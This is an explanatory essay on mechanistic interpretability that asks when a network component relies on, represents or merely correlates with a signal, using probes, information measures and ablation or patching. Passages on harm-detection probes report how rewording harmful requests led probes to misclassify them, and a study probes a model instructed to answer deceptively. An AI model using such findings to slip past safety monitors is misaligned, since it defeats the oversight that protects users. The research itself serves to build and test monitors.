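# Whether the internal components of AI systems base their outputs on signals

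## Components, signals and four meanings of "based on"

An artificial neural network turns an input, such as a piece of text, into an output through a long series of arithmetic steps. A training procedure sets the network's weights, the numbers that govern those steps, and the developers rarely know how the finished network works. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to find out, usually one part at a time. They often claim that a single part bases its output on something specific, such as the subject of the sentence or whether the user's request is harmful.

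"Based on" can mean four things in such a claim. A signal inside the network may carry information about harmfulness. The part's output may causally depend on that signal. The signal may represent harmfulness, so that it can be right or wrong about it. Or the signal may be the ground of the output, meaning a reason for it and not merely a cause. Evidence for one of these often does not establish the others. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two errors of this kind in the field's history. Researchers inferred that the network used information because the information was readable, and they treated proof that a part matters as proof of what the part does.

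### The parts of a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the rest of the model as a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron, a plain network of simple units. Every layer takes in the current vector, transforms it, and adds the result back. The residual stream is the running total of the original vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. It may be hundreds of numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. When researchers say that layers "read from" and "write to" the stream, they mean only this multiplying and adding.

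An attention layer consists of several attention heads that run in parallel. Each head multiplies the vector at each token by a matrix to get a shorter vector, often of 64 or 128 numbers. It then forms a weighted sum of these short vectors across tokens, with weights that depend on how well each pair of tokens matches. It multiplies the sum by another matrix and adds the product to the residual stream at the receiving token. This moves information from one position in the text to another. Because the heads' outputs add up, a researcher can study each head separately.

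An activation is the number or vector that a part of the network produces on a given input. A component is any learned part with identifiable inputs and outputs, such as a head, a layer or a single unit (also called a neuron). A signal is an internal quantity that varies with the input and reaches a component. Researchers partly choose how to divide a network into components. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that single neurons and heads tend to respond to several kinds of thing, so dividing a network by its architecture may not separate its functions.

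A signal can also be a direction rather than the activation of one neuron. For a vector *w* of length one, the dot product *w·h* measures how far the activation *h* extends along *w*, and it can depend on every neuron in the layer. Directions suit the residual stream especially well because its individual coordinates have no special meaning. Elhage and colleagues observe that rotating the whole stream, along with every matrix that touches it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Many researchers also hypothesize that directions encode features. *Putting a Face to Forgetting* (2026) describes this hypothesis as the claim that an activation is a sum of fixed vectors, one for each feature, each multiplied by how strongly that feature is present in the input.

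*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) notes that the word "feature" sometimes means something inside the model, such as a neuron or a direction, and sometimes a property of the input, such as a curve or the Golden Gate Bridge. Philosophers call the first the vehicle of a representation and the second its content. The forum essay *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* points out both uses in one well-known paper on image models, which describes features as "connected by weights" but also counts the heads of dogs as features. It is simplest to use "feature" for the property of the input and "signal" for the internal quantity that encodes it.

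### Signals during a run and signals during training

"Signal" also has a second meaning, which comes from training. During training, a procedure compares the network's output with a target, or scores it, and adjusts the weights to improve later outputs. The resulting error or score is the training signal. It is used to change the weights and plays no part in an ordinary run of the finished network, when the weights are fixed and only the activations vary with the input. The question of what a component bases its output on is about these ordinary runs.

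The signal used to train a network can differ greatly from the one the trained network responds to. Sharkey and colleagues mention image models that identify fish by the fingers of the anglers holding them up. The training labels described what was in the picture and may have been correct. But fingers appeared with fish in the photographs, so a network that detected fingers scored well. Someone who knew only the labels would expect the trained network to identify fish by their shape and colouring, and would mispredict some of its outputs. Training still helps explain how the component came to be as it is, and some theories of representation give it a larger role.

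### Which aspect, and under which description

A component is a function of its whole input vector, but a useful account of what its output is based on has to identify which aspect of the vector makes the difference. Answering "everything in the vector" is true in a sense but unhelpful, because most of what is in the vector doesn't affect the output. If a component computes *w·h*, for example, changing *h* at right angles to *w* doesn't change the output. Similarly, an attention head's matrices reduce a stream thousands of numbers wide to perhaps 128, so most directions in the stream have no effect on the head (leaving aside a step that rescales the vector first).

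Someone who has found the aspect still has to decide what to call it. Suppose an activation rises on texts about weapons. It may also rise on texts about violence and on texts with the vocabulary of crime reports, because these are largely the same texts. All three descriptions fit the same measurements, but they imply different activations on a history of medieval armour.

### The four readings in a thermostat

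An old-fashioned thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. When the room gets cold enough, the strip closes an electrical circuit and turns on the furnace. Does the thermostat base its output on the temperature of the room?

The bend of the strip carries information about the temperature, meaning that the two are statistically dependent, so knowing one helps in guessing the other. This doesn't depend on the rest of the machine, since a second strip, screwed to the wall and wired to nothing, carries the same information. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how several sciences talk about representation, gives the everyday example of heart rate, which carries information about how excited a person is. It adds that people in machine learning often use "representation" for this kind of dependence, so a paper that reports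 a representation of harmfulness may be claiming only a correlation.

The furnace relies on the wired strip, not the spare one. If the wired strip is held straight in a cold room, the furnace stays off, while bending the spare strip has no effect on the furnace. Reliance is always relative to some range of cases. If the switch closes at 18 degrees, the difference between 25 and 26 degrees changes the strip's bend but does not affect the furnace.

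Representation requires the possibility of error. If someone holds a lighter under the strip in a freezing room, the furnace will not light. We would naturally say that the thermostat has the temperature wrong, even though the strip is tracking its own temperature accurately. This is an error only if something makes the bend stand for the room's temperature, and here an engineer's purpose seems to do so. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) accordingly lists the possibility of misrepresentation as a separate criterion, alongside information and use. There is dispute over what could play the engineer's role for a component that nobody designed.

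On the fourth reading, the signal is a ground, meaning a reason for a belief. A woman who turns up the heating because the thermometer reads 12 degrees has a reason to think the room is cold. If she learns that the thermometer is broken, she can drop the belief or find another thermometer. The thermostat has no belief about the room, so the strip's bend can't be a reason for one. The cold just causes the furnace to light. The philosopher Robert Brandom makes the same distinction between a parrot that responds reliably to red things and a person who observes that something is red. Both discriminate, but on his account only the person has observational knowledge. So the wired strip meets the first three readings and plausibly fails the fourth, while the spare strip on the wall meets only the first.

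### A component with two candidate signals

A component small enough to write out in full makes the question sharper. Let its input be

*h = a·u + b·v*,

where *u* and *v* are vectors of length one at right angles to each other. The numbers *a* and *b* are each 0 or 1, equally often. Let *a* = 1 mean that the request is harmful and *b* = 1 that it contains a word from some list, "poison" among them. The two agree on 95% of inputs. The component computes *y = v·h*, and because *u* and *v* are at right angles the *a* term drops out, leaving *y = b*. An output of 1 flags the request.

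| Request | *a* (harmful) | *b* (listed word) | *h* | *y* | Share of inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to poison a neighbour's dog | 1 | 1 | *u + v* | 1 | 47.5% |
| How to make onion soup | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 47.5% |
| How to make a colleague's brakes fail | 1 | 0 | *u* | 0 | 2.5% |
| What to do when a dog has eaten rat poison | 0 | 1 | *v* | 1 | 2.5% |

On the first reading, the component bases *y* on both harm and listed words. An observer who sees only *y* can guess whether the request is harmful and be right 95 times in 100, compared with 50 by chance. On the second reading, the component bases *y* on listed words alone, because switching *a* from 0 to 1 with *b* held fixed never changes *y*. On the third reading, the answer depends on what the signal along *v* stands for. The signal is never wrong if it stands for listed words, but it is wrong on one input in twenty if it stands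 for harm. The formula doesn't determine which of these it stands for, or whether a ground is present.

A second component computes *u·h*, and so outputs *a*. It gives the same results as the first on 95% of inputs, and the two would be indistinguishable on a test set made only of the first two rows. They differ on the remaining 5%, where the first component passes the question about the brakes and flags the worried dog owner. That share could change. If people with harmful requests learn to avoid the list, every harmful request moves to the third row, and the first component goes from catching 95% of them to catching none, while the second is unaffected.

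Unlike a real model, the toy example comes with *u* and *v* already labelled. Its assumption that harmfulness has its own direction has some support in real models. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports one direction for harmfulness and a different one for refusing, and finds that shifting a harmless instruction's activations along the harmfulness direction could lead models to treat the instruction as harmful.

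### Predicting behaviour and trusting detectors

Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) open *The Quest for the Right Mediator* with nearly the same puzzle in a full-sized model: when a model refuses a request, is the cause an underlying concept of toxicity or a superficial correlate, such as the mention of a demographic group? They care because the first would be much more likely to generalise robustly and safely. Past behaviour cannot settle this if the two have always occurred together. Knowing which signal the output relies on lets us predict what the model will do with inputs nobody has tried.

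The other practical reason is that people have begun to use internal signals as alarms. A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off a network's activations. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for misuse already run in user-facing versions of Google's Gemini. It also found that probes can fail when real traffic differs from the training data, for instance when inputs are much longer. A probe sits outside the network it monitors, but it takes in the same kind of vector as the toy component, and it too could respond either to harm or to features that usually accompany harm.

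*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested which of the two such probes pick up. The probes scored above 98% on requests from the collections used in training. On two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, accuracy fell to between 0 and 43%, so the probes classified most of the harmful requests as harmless. The team then had a language model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones with the same grammar and length, turning a question about making a bomb into one about making bread. The probes classified only 8 to 37% of these correctly, but 83 to 100% once the requests had also been paraphrased. Evidently the probes were responding largely to how harmful requests are worded. The activations may still have held a better signal, because the training data came almost entirely from cases like those in the first two rows of the table, and training on those cases does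 not favor *a* over *b*.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, used training data that supplies some of that pressure. The same alarming words appear in both unsafe and safe prompts, so a question about killing a person has a counterpart about killing a Python process. He measured AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, where 0.5 is guessing. On held-out types of prompt from the same collection, probes on four models reached 0.88 to 0.93, compared with 0.73 for the best classifier that saw only the text. On prompts from other sources, their lead shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and they flagged 29 to 42% of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly detect the appearance of harm. That seems right, and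 it probably places them somewhere between the two toy components. However, he ran no causal test and didn't measure the models' behavior. His figures concern what an external classifier can extract, and the networks' own components may depend on quite different directions.

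## Whether a signal carries the information

Mutual information measures how much knowing a signal helps in guessing a property. The starting point is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the signal, which information theorists call entropy:

*H(T) = −Σ p(t) log₂ p(t)*

Here *T* is the property, *p(t)* is the probability of each value *t* it can take, and the sum runs over all the values. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0. *H(T | S)* is the average uncertainty that remains for someone who knows the signal *S*. The mutual information is the difference:

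*I(T; S) = H(T) − H(T | S)*

The toy component receives *h = a·u + b·v* and computes *y = b*. Harmful and harmless requests are equally common, so *a* has an entropy of 1 bit. Since *u·h* equals *a* and *v·h* equals *b*, *h* determines both exactly and carries 1 bit of information about each.

Guessing *a* from *y* alone is right 95% of the time, which leaves 0.29 bits of uncertainty about *a*. So *y* carries about 0.71 bits about *a*, even though the component ignores *a*. This figure depends on the mix of requests as much as on the component. If everyone with a harmful request avoided the listed words, the figure would drop below 0.03 bits, even though the component would still compute the same thing.

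### Training and testing a probe

In a real model the researcher isn't given *u* and *v*, and entropies are hard to compute for vectors with thousands of coordinates, so she trains a probe. She collects a few thousand requests and labels each one as harmful or harmless. She runs the network on every request, with its weights fixed, and saves the activation *h* at one layer and one token, often the last token of the prompt. She then sets aside part of the data for testing. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) follow a common procedure. They train on 80% of the examples, test on the other 20%, and fit a new probe for every layer.

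A linear probe has one weight for each coordinate of *h*, plus a constant *c*. It computes

*p = σ(w·h + c)*,

where *σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z)* turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The result *p* is the estimated probability that the request is harmful. Training adjusts *w* and *c* to reduce the average log loss, which is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. There is usually also a penalty on large weights. Finally the researcher counts how often *p* falls on the correct side of one half in the test data, and compares this with guessing.

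The loss also gives an estimate of the mutual information. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) shows that the signal carries at least *H(T)* minus the probe's average loss. Suppose a probe receives only *y* and assigns 95% probability to whichever label *y* suggests. Its loss is 0.29 bits, so the bound equals the true mutual information, 0.71 bits. An overconfident probe that assigns 99% has a loss of 0.35 bits on the same requests, which lowers the bound to 0.65. Apart from sampling error, a bad probe can only make the signal look less informative than it is.

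The training examples affect which direction the probe finds. Suppose the researcher trains a probe for harm on the toy activations, but all her examples are either harmful with a listed word or harmless without one. The only activations in her data are *u + v* and 0, so a linear probe with a weight penalty points along *u + v*. It scores 100% on test data of the same kind, but gives a probability of exactly one half on the questions about the colleague's brakes and the poisoned dog. The activation carries the full bit about harm in all these cases, but the probe misses part of it.

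### When the probe does the work

A probe need not be linear. It could be a network in its own right, and then it might work out the property from raw material in the activation. Information theory doesn't object to this. The data-processing inequality states that for any function *f*,

*I(T; f(S)) ≤ I(T; S)*.

Processing a signal can lose information but never add any, so no layer of a language model carries more information about a property of a text than the text itself. Pimentel and colleagues point out that a layer typically doesn't carry less either. If no two sentences produce exactly the same activations, which is a mild assumption for vectors of real numbers, then someone could in principle recover the sentence from the activations. The activations and the text then carry the same amount of information about the property, and a sufficiently powerful probe will find in a layer everything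 that a sufficiently powerful reader could find in the text.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of a probe's accuracy could come from the probe itself. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model from 2018, to label each word with one of 45 parts of speech. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and used it wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always be labelled a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising which word has which label. Their measure, selectivity, is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

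| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Parts of speech (%) | Random labels (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes perform about equally well on the real task. But the large nonlinear probe could learn almost any labelling of the vocabulary, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo had organised words by part of speech.

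Pimentel and colleagues reject the worry that a probe might learn to compute a property itself instead of reading it from the representation. They argue that the two cases don't differ in terms of information, so researchers should use the strongest probe they can train. For comparison, they simplify the signal rather than scramble the labels, measuring how much more information the full activation contains than the identity of the word alone. For BERT, another 2018 model, the activation contained more information about parts of speech in only five of eleven languages. This suggests that most of what the probes found was already available from the word's identity.

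Success on the control task also depends partly on the activations, not only on the probe, because the random labels depend on which word is present and activations encode which word is present. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that prompts the language model for the label. It reached 74% on random labels, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. Hewitt and Liang's results also show the effect of the activations. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0), and they suggest that word identity is easier to extract from the first. Selectivity therefore partly measures the layer. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) offers an alternative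 that includes complexity directly in the measure. It counts the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, and a probe that memorises needs many bits.

Control tasks, which are still in use, catch memorising, but they don't catch a probe that has found a different property which usually accompanies the target. For example, a probe for harm that receives only the toy output *y* scores 95% on real labels and about 50% on labels drawn at random for each request. Its selectivity is 45 points, although *y* responds only to listed words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, therefore overstates the evidence when it presents high selectivity as a sign that the activations genuinely encode the target property.

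A control has to match the shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), for example, uses probes to predict whether a state from a model's written reasoning will lead to the answer when copied into another run. Early states succeed more often than late ones, so a probe could do well by detecting how far along the reasoning the state came from. The control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls, by an average of 0.28 in AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other. Position can't explain that margin, though some other shortcut might.

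### Information for a limited reader

Pimentel and colleagues concede that their argument leaves a gap, which is a formal account of how easy the information is to extract. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) had offered one, with intercepted military messages as the example. An encrypted message has high mutual information with the enemy's plans, but it's useless to someone who can't break the code. The theory therefore fixes a set *V* of functions that the reader is able to compute, and defines the usable information as

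*I_V(S → T) = H_V(T) − H_V(T | S)*.

*H_V(T | S)* is the lowest average log loss that any function in *V* can achieve when given the signal, and *H_V(T)* is the lowest without it. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes that if *V* contains every possible function, the difference between the two is ordinary mutual information.

Mutual information and usable information can differ widely. Suppose a signal consists of two independent, fair coin flips, *p* and *q*, each 0 or 1, and the property is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The signal determines the property, so the mutual information is 1 bit. But the information usable by a linear probe is 0, because no weighting of *p* and *q* predicts the property better, in log loss, than a constant guess of one half. If a layer of the network adds a third number, the product *pq*, the usable information rises to 1 bit, because the property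 equals *p + q − 2pq*, which is linear in the three numbers.

The extra layer changed the format of the information without adding any, so the data-processing inequality still holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) likewise describes processing as making existing information more usable. That description captures what a network's layers accomplish much better than mutual information does, since mutual information can only stay the same or fall from layer to layer.

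If *V* is the set of functions that a component of a given type could compute with some choice of weights, then usable information measures what such a component could extract. A probe can therefore show what is extractable with some choice of weights, but not what the component's actual weights extract. In the toy case, *V* contains every dot product *w·h*, so *a* and *b* are equally usable, at one bit each. The component has *w = v*, so it extracts only *b*.

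### Why linear probes

Most researchers use linear probes, and there is a decent argument for doing so. Every part of a transformer that reads the residual stream begins by multiplying it by a matrix. If a property lies along a direction, any later component can pick it up in that first step. If recovering the property takes a three-layer network, a later component would have to do the same computation before it could respond to the property. On this view, success with a linear probe shows that the rest of the network can use the information with little further computation. The counterargument, which Hewitt and Liang attribute to earlier work on probes, is that networks might encode useful properties nonlinearly, and a linear probe would miss them.

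Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that the architecture forces models to represent information linearly. They prove that any property that passes through a linear step, such as an attention head's matrices or the final matrix that produces the next-token scores, must lie in a subspace that is the same in every context. If a linear step gives a property the score *w·h*, where *h* is the activation and *w* is a fixed vector, then two activations with the same score can differ only at right angles to *w*, so everything relevant to the property lies along *w*.

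The theorem is correct, but its definition of a "communicable" property already assumes that a linear step can recover the property. It therefore shows that linearly readable properties have fixed directions, but not that a network must make harmfulness, or any other property, linearly readable.

Their experiment is more informative. They trained a small transformer to divide whole numbers modulo 97, and replaced the usual final matrix with a multi-layer perceptron. In a typical run the perceptron was right about 95% of the time, while a linear probe on the same activations was right about 20% of the time. In some runs the network arranged the numbers in a circle, and then the linear probe succeeded too. So a network can use formats that linear probes miss when a nonlinear component reads its activations. Ordinary transformers also have such components, because every block contains a multi-layer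 perceptron. Saurez and colleagues limit their claim to linear steps and add that the computation of attention weights may not follow it. A linear probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that the network can't use the information. Its success is better evidence that the network can use the information, but doesn't show whether it does.

### Present in the activations, missing from the answer

In several experiments reported in 2026, models answered wrongly while a probe recovered the right answer from their activations. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (Karim, Sheaib and colleagues, 2026), the prompt assigns a different word to each of two names, then asks for the first name's word. Hundreds of tokens of filler separate the assignments from the question and repeat the wrong word twelve times. With 256 tokens of filler, Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, ranked the correct word above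 the other candidates on only 25.5% of 800 trials. The team used half the trials to train a linear probe on the residual stream at the point of answering. On test trials where the model gave a wrong candidate, the final-layer probe identified the correct word 73.9% of the time, compared with about 2% for guessing among the roughly 50 candidates. The same probe scored 8.3% in the middle of the network.

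Karim and colleagues compare the probe only with the 2% expected from guessing among 50 words, which is a low baseline. A probe that detected which two words the prompt had assigned, but not which name each went with, could already score 50%. The 73.9% exceeds that, but accuracy falls to 39.0% with 512 tokens of filler. In a harder version with three assigned words, where the corresponding baseline is 33%, the probe scored 35.4% and 12.4% at the two distances. The evidence that the model had stored the correct pairing therefore rests mainly on the easiest condition.

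They also define "used" information as the mutual information between the correct word and the model's choice. This measures correlation, so the toy component would count as using 0.71 bits about harm when it uses none. The definition can also miss information that the model does use. A signal may raise the score of the correct word, but not enough for that word to win, so its effect doesn't show in the choice. There is some sign of this in the study. When the team copied activations from easier runs into failing ones, late attention layers tended to move the output towards the correct word, and late multi-layer perceptrons moved it away. The information described as "present but not used" may instead be used but outweighed.

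Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, found a similar gap on questions about cause and effect. They used 80 questions whose stated evidence contradicts common sense, such as a story in which smoking prevents lung cancer. They trained a linear probe only on questions that agree with common sense, then froze it. Across eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the probe recovered the answer that the evidence supports at least 96.9% of the time. The models' own Yes or No answers were correct on 35 to 52.5% of the questions. Probes trained on shuffled labels scored 30 to 36 points lower than the original probe.

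The information in this signal does reach the models' output in some formats. In one model, Ding and Zhang removed the direction from the activations and measured how differently the model responded to a question and its reverse, such as whether smoking causes cancer and whether cancer causes smoking. On 30 commonsense pairs, the difference shrank by 96%, compared with under 1% for a random direction. However, shifting the activation along the direction did not reliably change the Yes or No. The wording of the question also mattered: one model scored 26% when asked for an ordinary Yes or No, but 99% when asked to choose between two labelled arrows. Ding and Zhang acknowledge that their labels partly coincide with the format of the question and that probes transfer poorly between phrasings, so the 96.9% probably overstates how well the models encode causal direction as such.

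Ye and colleagues report the largest gap between probe accuracy and model accuracy. On a bracket-matching task, probes recovered the depth of nesting (how many brackets are open) from the activations of Gemma-2-9B, a Google model, with 82% accuracy, while the model got 0% of the answers right. But a model could track the depth, and even use it, and still fail because it lost track of which kinds of brackets were open. The depth labels also come from the written reasoning steps, so the probe may have recovered a number that the model had just processed as text.

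In *Decodability is Not Causality* (September 2026), Tiwari, Davis and colleagues studied a probe that does matter to behaviour. They gave the same Gemma model true and false statements, told it to answer deceptively, and took a probe direction that separated the two kinds of statement with an AUC of 0.98. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned set, which here had 16,384. They ranked these directions by how closely they line up with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's True or False answer is to them. Only 12 directions were in the top 100 of both rankings.

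They then removed small sets of directions and counted how often the answer flipped. The sets were equal in size, averaging 23 directions over five repetitions. Removing directions high in both rankings flipped 10.5% of answers, compared with 5.9% for directions high only in the probe's ranking and 1.0% for random directions. Removing the directions high only in the probe's ranking changed the probe's reading much more than removing those high in both.

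The study shows that a probe's weights are a poor guide to which parts of the activation affect the answers. A direction can align well with the probe but rarely be active, so removing it changes little. Removing the 16 directions that aligned best with the probe flipped 6.1% of answers, while removing 16 chosen for both alignment and activity flipped 17.6%. Removing the whole probe direction flipped 18.1%, so the study does not show that the truthfulness signal is decodable but unused, despite its title.

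### The same dispute in neuroscience

Neuroscientists were arguing about this well before language models. In a typical decoding experiment, a scanner records activity across many small volumes of a volunteer's brain while she looks at pictures, and a classifier learns to identify the picture from the pattern of activity. The philosophers J. Brendan Ritchie, David Kaplan and Colin Klein (2019) argue in *Decoding the Brain* that the classifier's success does not show that the brain region represents what the classifier can identify. They call the inference they reject the decoder's dictum.

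Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein's central point is that the experimenter supplies the classifier. It will use any difference in the recordings that separates the pictures, whether or not anything else in the brain responds to that difference. For example, everything we can see about a face passes through the retina, so a strong enough classifier could identify faces from retinal activity, but hardly anyone would say that the retina represents whose face it is. Defenders of decoding answer that they use linear classifiers for this reason. A single neuron can roughly compute a weighted sum of its inputs, so the next neurons could also extract any information that a linear classifier can. Faces are not linearly readable from the retina, but they become so at later stages of visual processing. The critics reply that even if some neuron could compute the weighted sum, that doesn't show that any neuron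 does.

The best defence of decoding combines it with behavioural evidence, as Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein themselves suggest. If a volunteer responds more slowly when her brain activity lies close to the classifier's boundary between two categories, her brain is more likely to be using the same information as the classifier. This is evidence, but it can still mislead when properties are correlated. In the toy component, a perfect probe for harm predicts the output *y* on 95% of requests, but it has no predictive power among requests that all contain a listed word, or among requests that all lack one.

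Decoding supports stronger conclusions when it fails than when it succeeds. If an activation carries no information about a property on some population of inputs, a component that receives only that activation cannot produce an output that tracks the property on those inputs. A failed probe does not prove that the information is absent, since a stronger probe might find it, but repeated failures with strong probes make that less likely. When a probe succeeds, neuroscientists mostly have to guess what the next neurons extract from the signal. People who study artificial networks have an advantage because they have every weight of the component that receives the signal, and they can change the signal and run the network again.

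## Whether the output depends on the signal

The computer scientist Judea Pearl and the philosopher James Woodward, among others, developed the interventionist account of causation, on which *X* causes *Y* if some intervention on *X* would change *Y*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* gives the example of a barometer. Low air pressure moves the needle and also brings storms. A low reading is therefore good evidence of a storm, but moving the needle by hand won't cause one.

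Pearl writes *do(X = x)* for setting *X* to the value *x*, as opposed to observing that it has that value. The toy component outputs *b* (a listed word), which agrees with *a* (harm) on 95% of requests. So

*P(y = 1 | a = 1) = 0.95*, but *P(y = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 0.5*.

Setting *a* to 1 doesn't change *b*, which is 1 for half of all requests, so *P(y = 1 | do(a = 1)) = 0.5*. Setting *a* to 0 gives the same probability, so *a* has no effect on *y*. In contrast, *P(y = 1 | do(b = 1)) = 1*.

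For Woodward, an intervention on *X* must fix the value of *X* by itself. It must not affect *Y* by a route that bypasses *X*, share a cause with *Y* that bypasses *X*, or change the other causes of *Y*. Rewriting a request often breaks these conditions. Changing "How to poison a neighbour's dog" to "How to feed a neighbour's dog" takes *a* from 1 to 0, and *y* also drops from 1 to 0, but only because the word "poison" is gone. Someone with access to the activations can change *a* without changing *b*.

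### What a claim of reliance has to specify

"The component relies on the signal" is incomplete as it stands. It needs to name the signal, the kind of intervention, the baseline (the value that replaces the signal's own) and the range of inputs. Then reliance is something we can measure:

*R = average over inputs x in D of | y(x) − y(x; do(S = s′)) |*

*D* is the range of inputs, *S* is the signal and *s′* is the baseline. The component relies on the signal in that setting if *R* is above zero.

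Changing any of the four can change the conclusion. When we switch the signal to its opposite, *R* is 0 if the signal is *a* and 1 if it is *b*. If we set *b* to a baseline of 0 on requests without a listed word, the outputs stay the same, because *b* was already 0. With a baseline of 1, the same requests all get flagged. If we keep the baseline at 0 but use requests that contain a listed word, every output changes.

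When a signal reaches a component by more than one route, whether the component relies on it can depend on the kind of intervention. Suppose a second component receives both *y* and *h*, and outputs *z = y − v·h*. This is always 0, since both terms equal *b*. Changing *b* in the residual stream, before either component reads it, leaves *z* at 0. Changing *b* only in the first component's input makes *z* either 1 or −1.

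Once someone has fixed the four items, the network determines the answer, so reliance isn't subjective. Woodward's account likewise defines the size of a causal effect relative to background circumstances.

### Removing a signal

The simplest intervention is zero ablation, which sets the signal to zero. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) object in *Interpretability in the Wild* that zero is an arbitrary value. Later components may depend on the signal's average value as a constant, so zeroing it can disturb them for reasons unrelated to the task. Mean ablation replaces the signal with its average over a set of reference inputs. Resample ablation replaces it with its value on another input, drawn at random.

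For the toy component and the signal *b*, *R* is one half under all three methods, but the outputs differ. Zero ablation makes *y* = 0 on every request. Mean ablation makes *y* = 0.5, a value the component never normally produces. Resampling gives ordinary values, which are wrong half the time.

Mean and resample ablation also leave in place whatever is constant across the reference inputs. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) demonstrate this in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, using a tiny transformer whose weights were compiled from a known program. At each position in a text, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One attention head takes only the characters' positions directly from the input. These positions are the same in every text, so resampling that connection changes nothing and makes it look unnecessary. Zeroing the connection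 removes the positions and makes it look essential. Both results are correct, because the head depends on the position signal but that signal doesn't vary between texts.

A researcher can also remove a single direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. For a vector *w* of length one, the new activation is

*h′ = h − (w·h)w*.

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) built on this in *Amnesic Probing*. They trained a linear probe for a property such as part of speech and removed the probe's direction from BERT's activations. They repeated this with new probes until linear probes could no longer recover the property, then had the model predict words from the altered activations. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. A probe's accuracy on a property was a poor indicator of how much removing that property damaged the model's predictions.

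The method depends on finding the right direction. In the toy case, removing *u* leaves *y* unchanged. But if a probe is trained only on harmful requests that contain a listed word and harmless requests that don't, its direction is *u + v*. Removing that direction sets the activations for both kinds of request to zero, so the component stops flagging anything in the data. A researcher who thought this direction represented harm would wrongly conclude that the component relied on harm.

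### Swapping a signal

Activation patching replaces a signal with the value it has on one specific other input. The researcher runs the network on a source input and saves an activation. She then runs the network on a base input, overwrites the corresponding activation with the saved one, and lets the later layers compute as usual. Finally, she compares the output with the output of an unmodified run on the base input.

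The choice of inputs affects what patching can show. Patching the whole of *h* from the request about poisoning a neighbour's dog into the one about onion soup changes *y* from 0 to 1. The two requests differ in both *a* and *b*, so this result doesn't show which one caused the change. If *h* comes from the request about a colleague's brakes instead, only *a* differs from the soup request, and *y* stays at 0.

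Subspace patching swaps only part of the vector. In the simplest case it swaps a single direction *w*:

*h′ = h + (w·h_source − w·h)w*

With *w = u*, this replaces *a* and never changes *y*, whichever two requests we use. With *w = v*, it replaces *b*, and *y* flips whenever the two requests differ in *b*. This is the clearest evidence available that the component relies on *b* and not on *a*. In a real model, researchers must first find *u* and *v*, and a patch along a badly chosen direction can give misleading results.

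### Direct and indirect effects

A signal may reach the output both directly and through other components. Let *X* be the input, *Z* an intermediate activation, and *Y(x, z)* the output when the input is *x* and *Z* has the value *z*. *Z(x)* is the value that *Z* takes by itself on input *x*. When the input changes from *x* to *x′*, the three effects are:

*Total effect = Y(x′, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))*

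*Direct effect = Y(x′, Z(x)) − Y(x, Z(x))*

*Indirect effect through Z = Y(x, Z(x′)) − Y(x, Z(x))*

The total effect is the change in the output when the input changes and everything responds. The direct effect is the change when the input changes but *Z* keeps its old value. The indirect effect is the change when the input stays the same but *Z* takes the value it would have had on the other input, as in activation patching. Mueller and colleagues treat the indirect effect as the field's standard measure of a component's importance, though they write it with the opposite sign.

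In the example with *z = y − v·h*, where *y* is the intermediate activation, changing *b* from 0 to 1 has a total effect of 0 on *z*, which is the sum of a direct effect of −1 and an indirect effect of 1. Someone who measured only the total effect would miss both dependencies.

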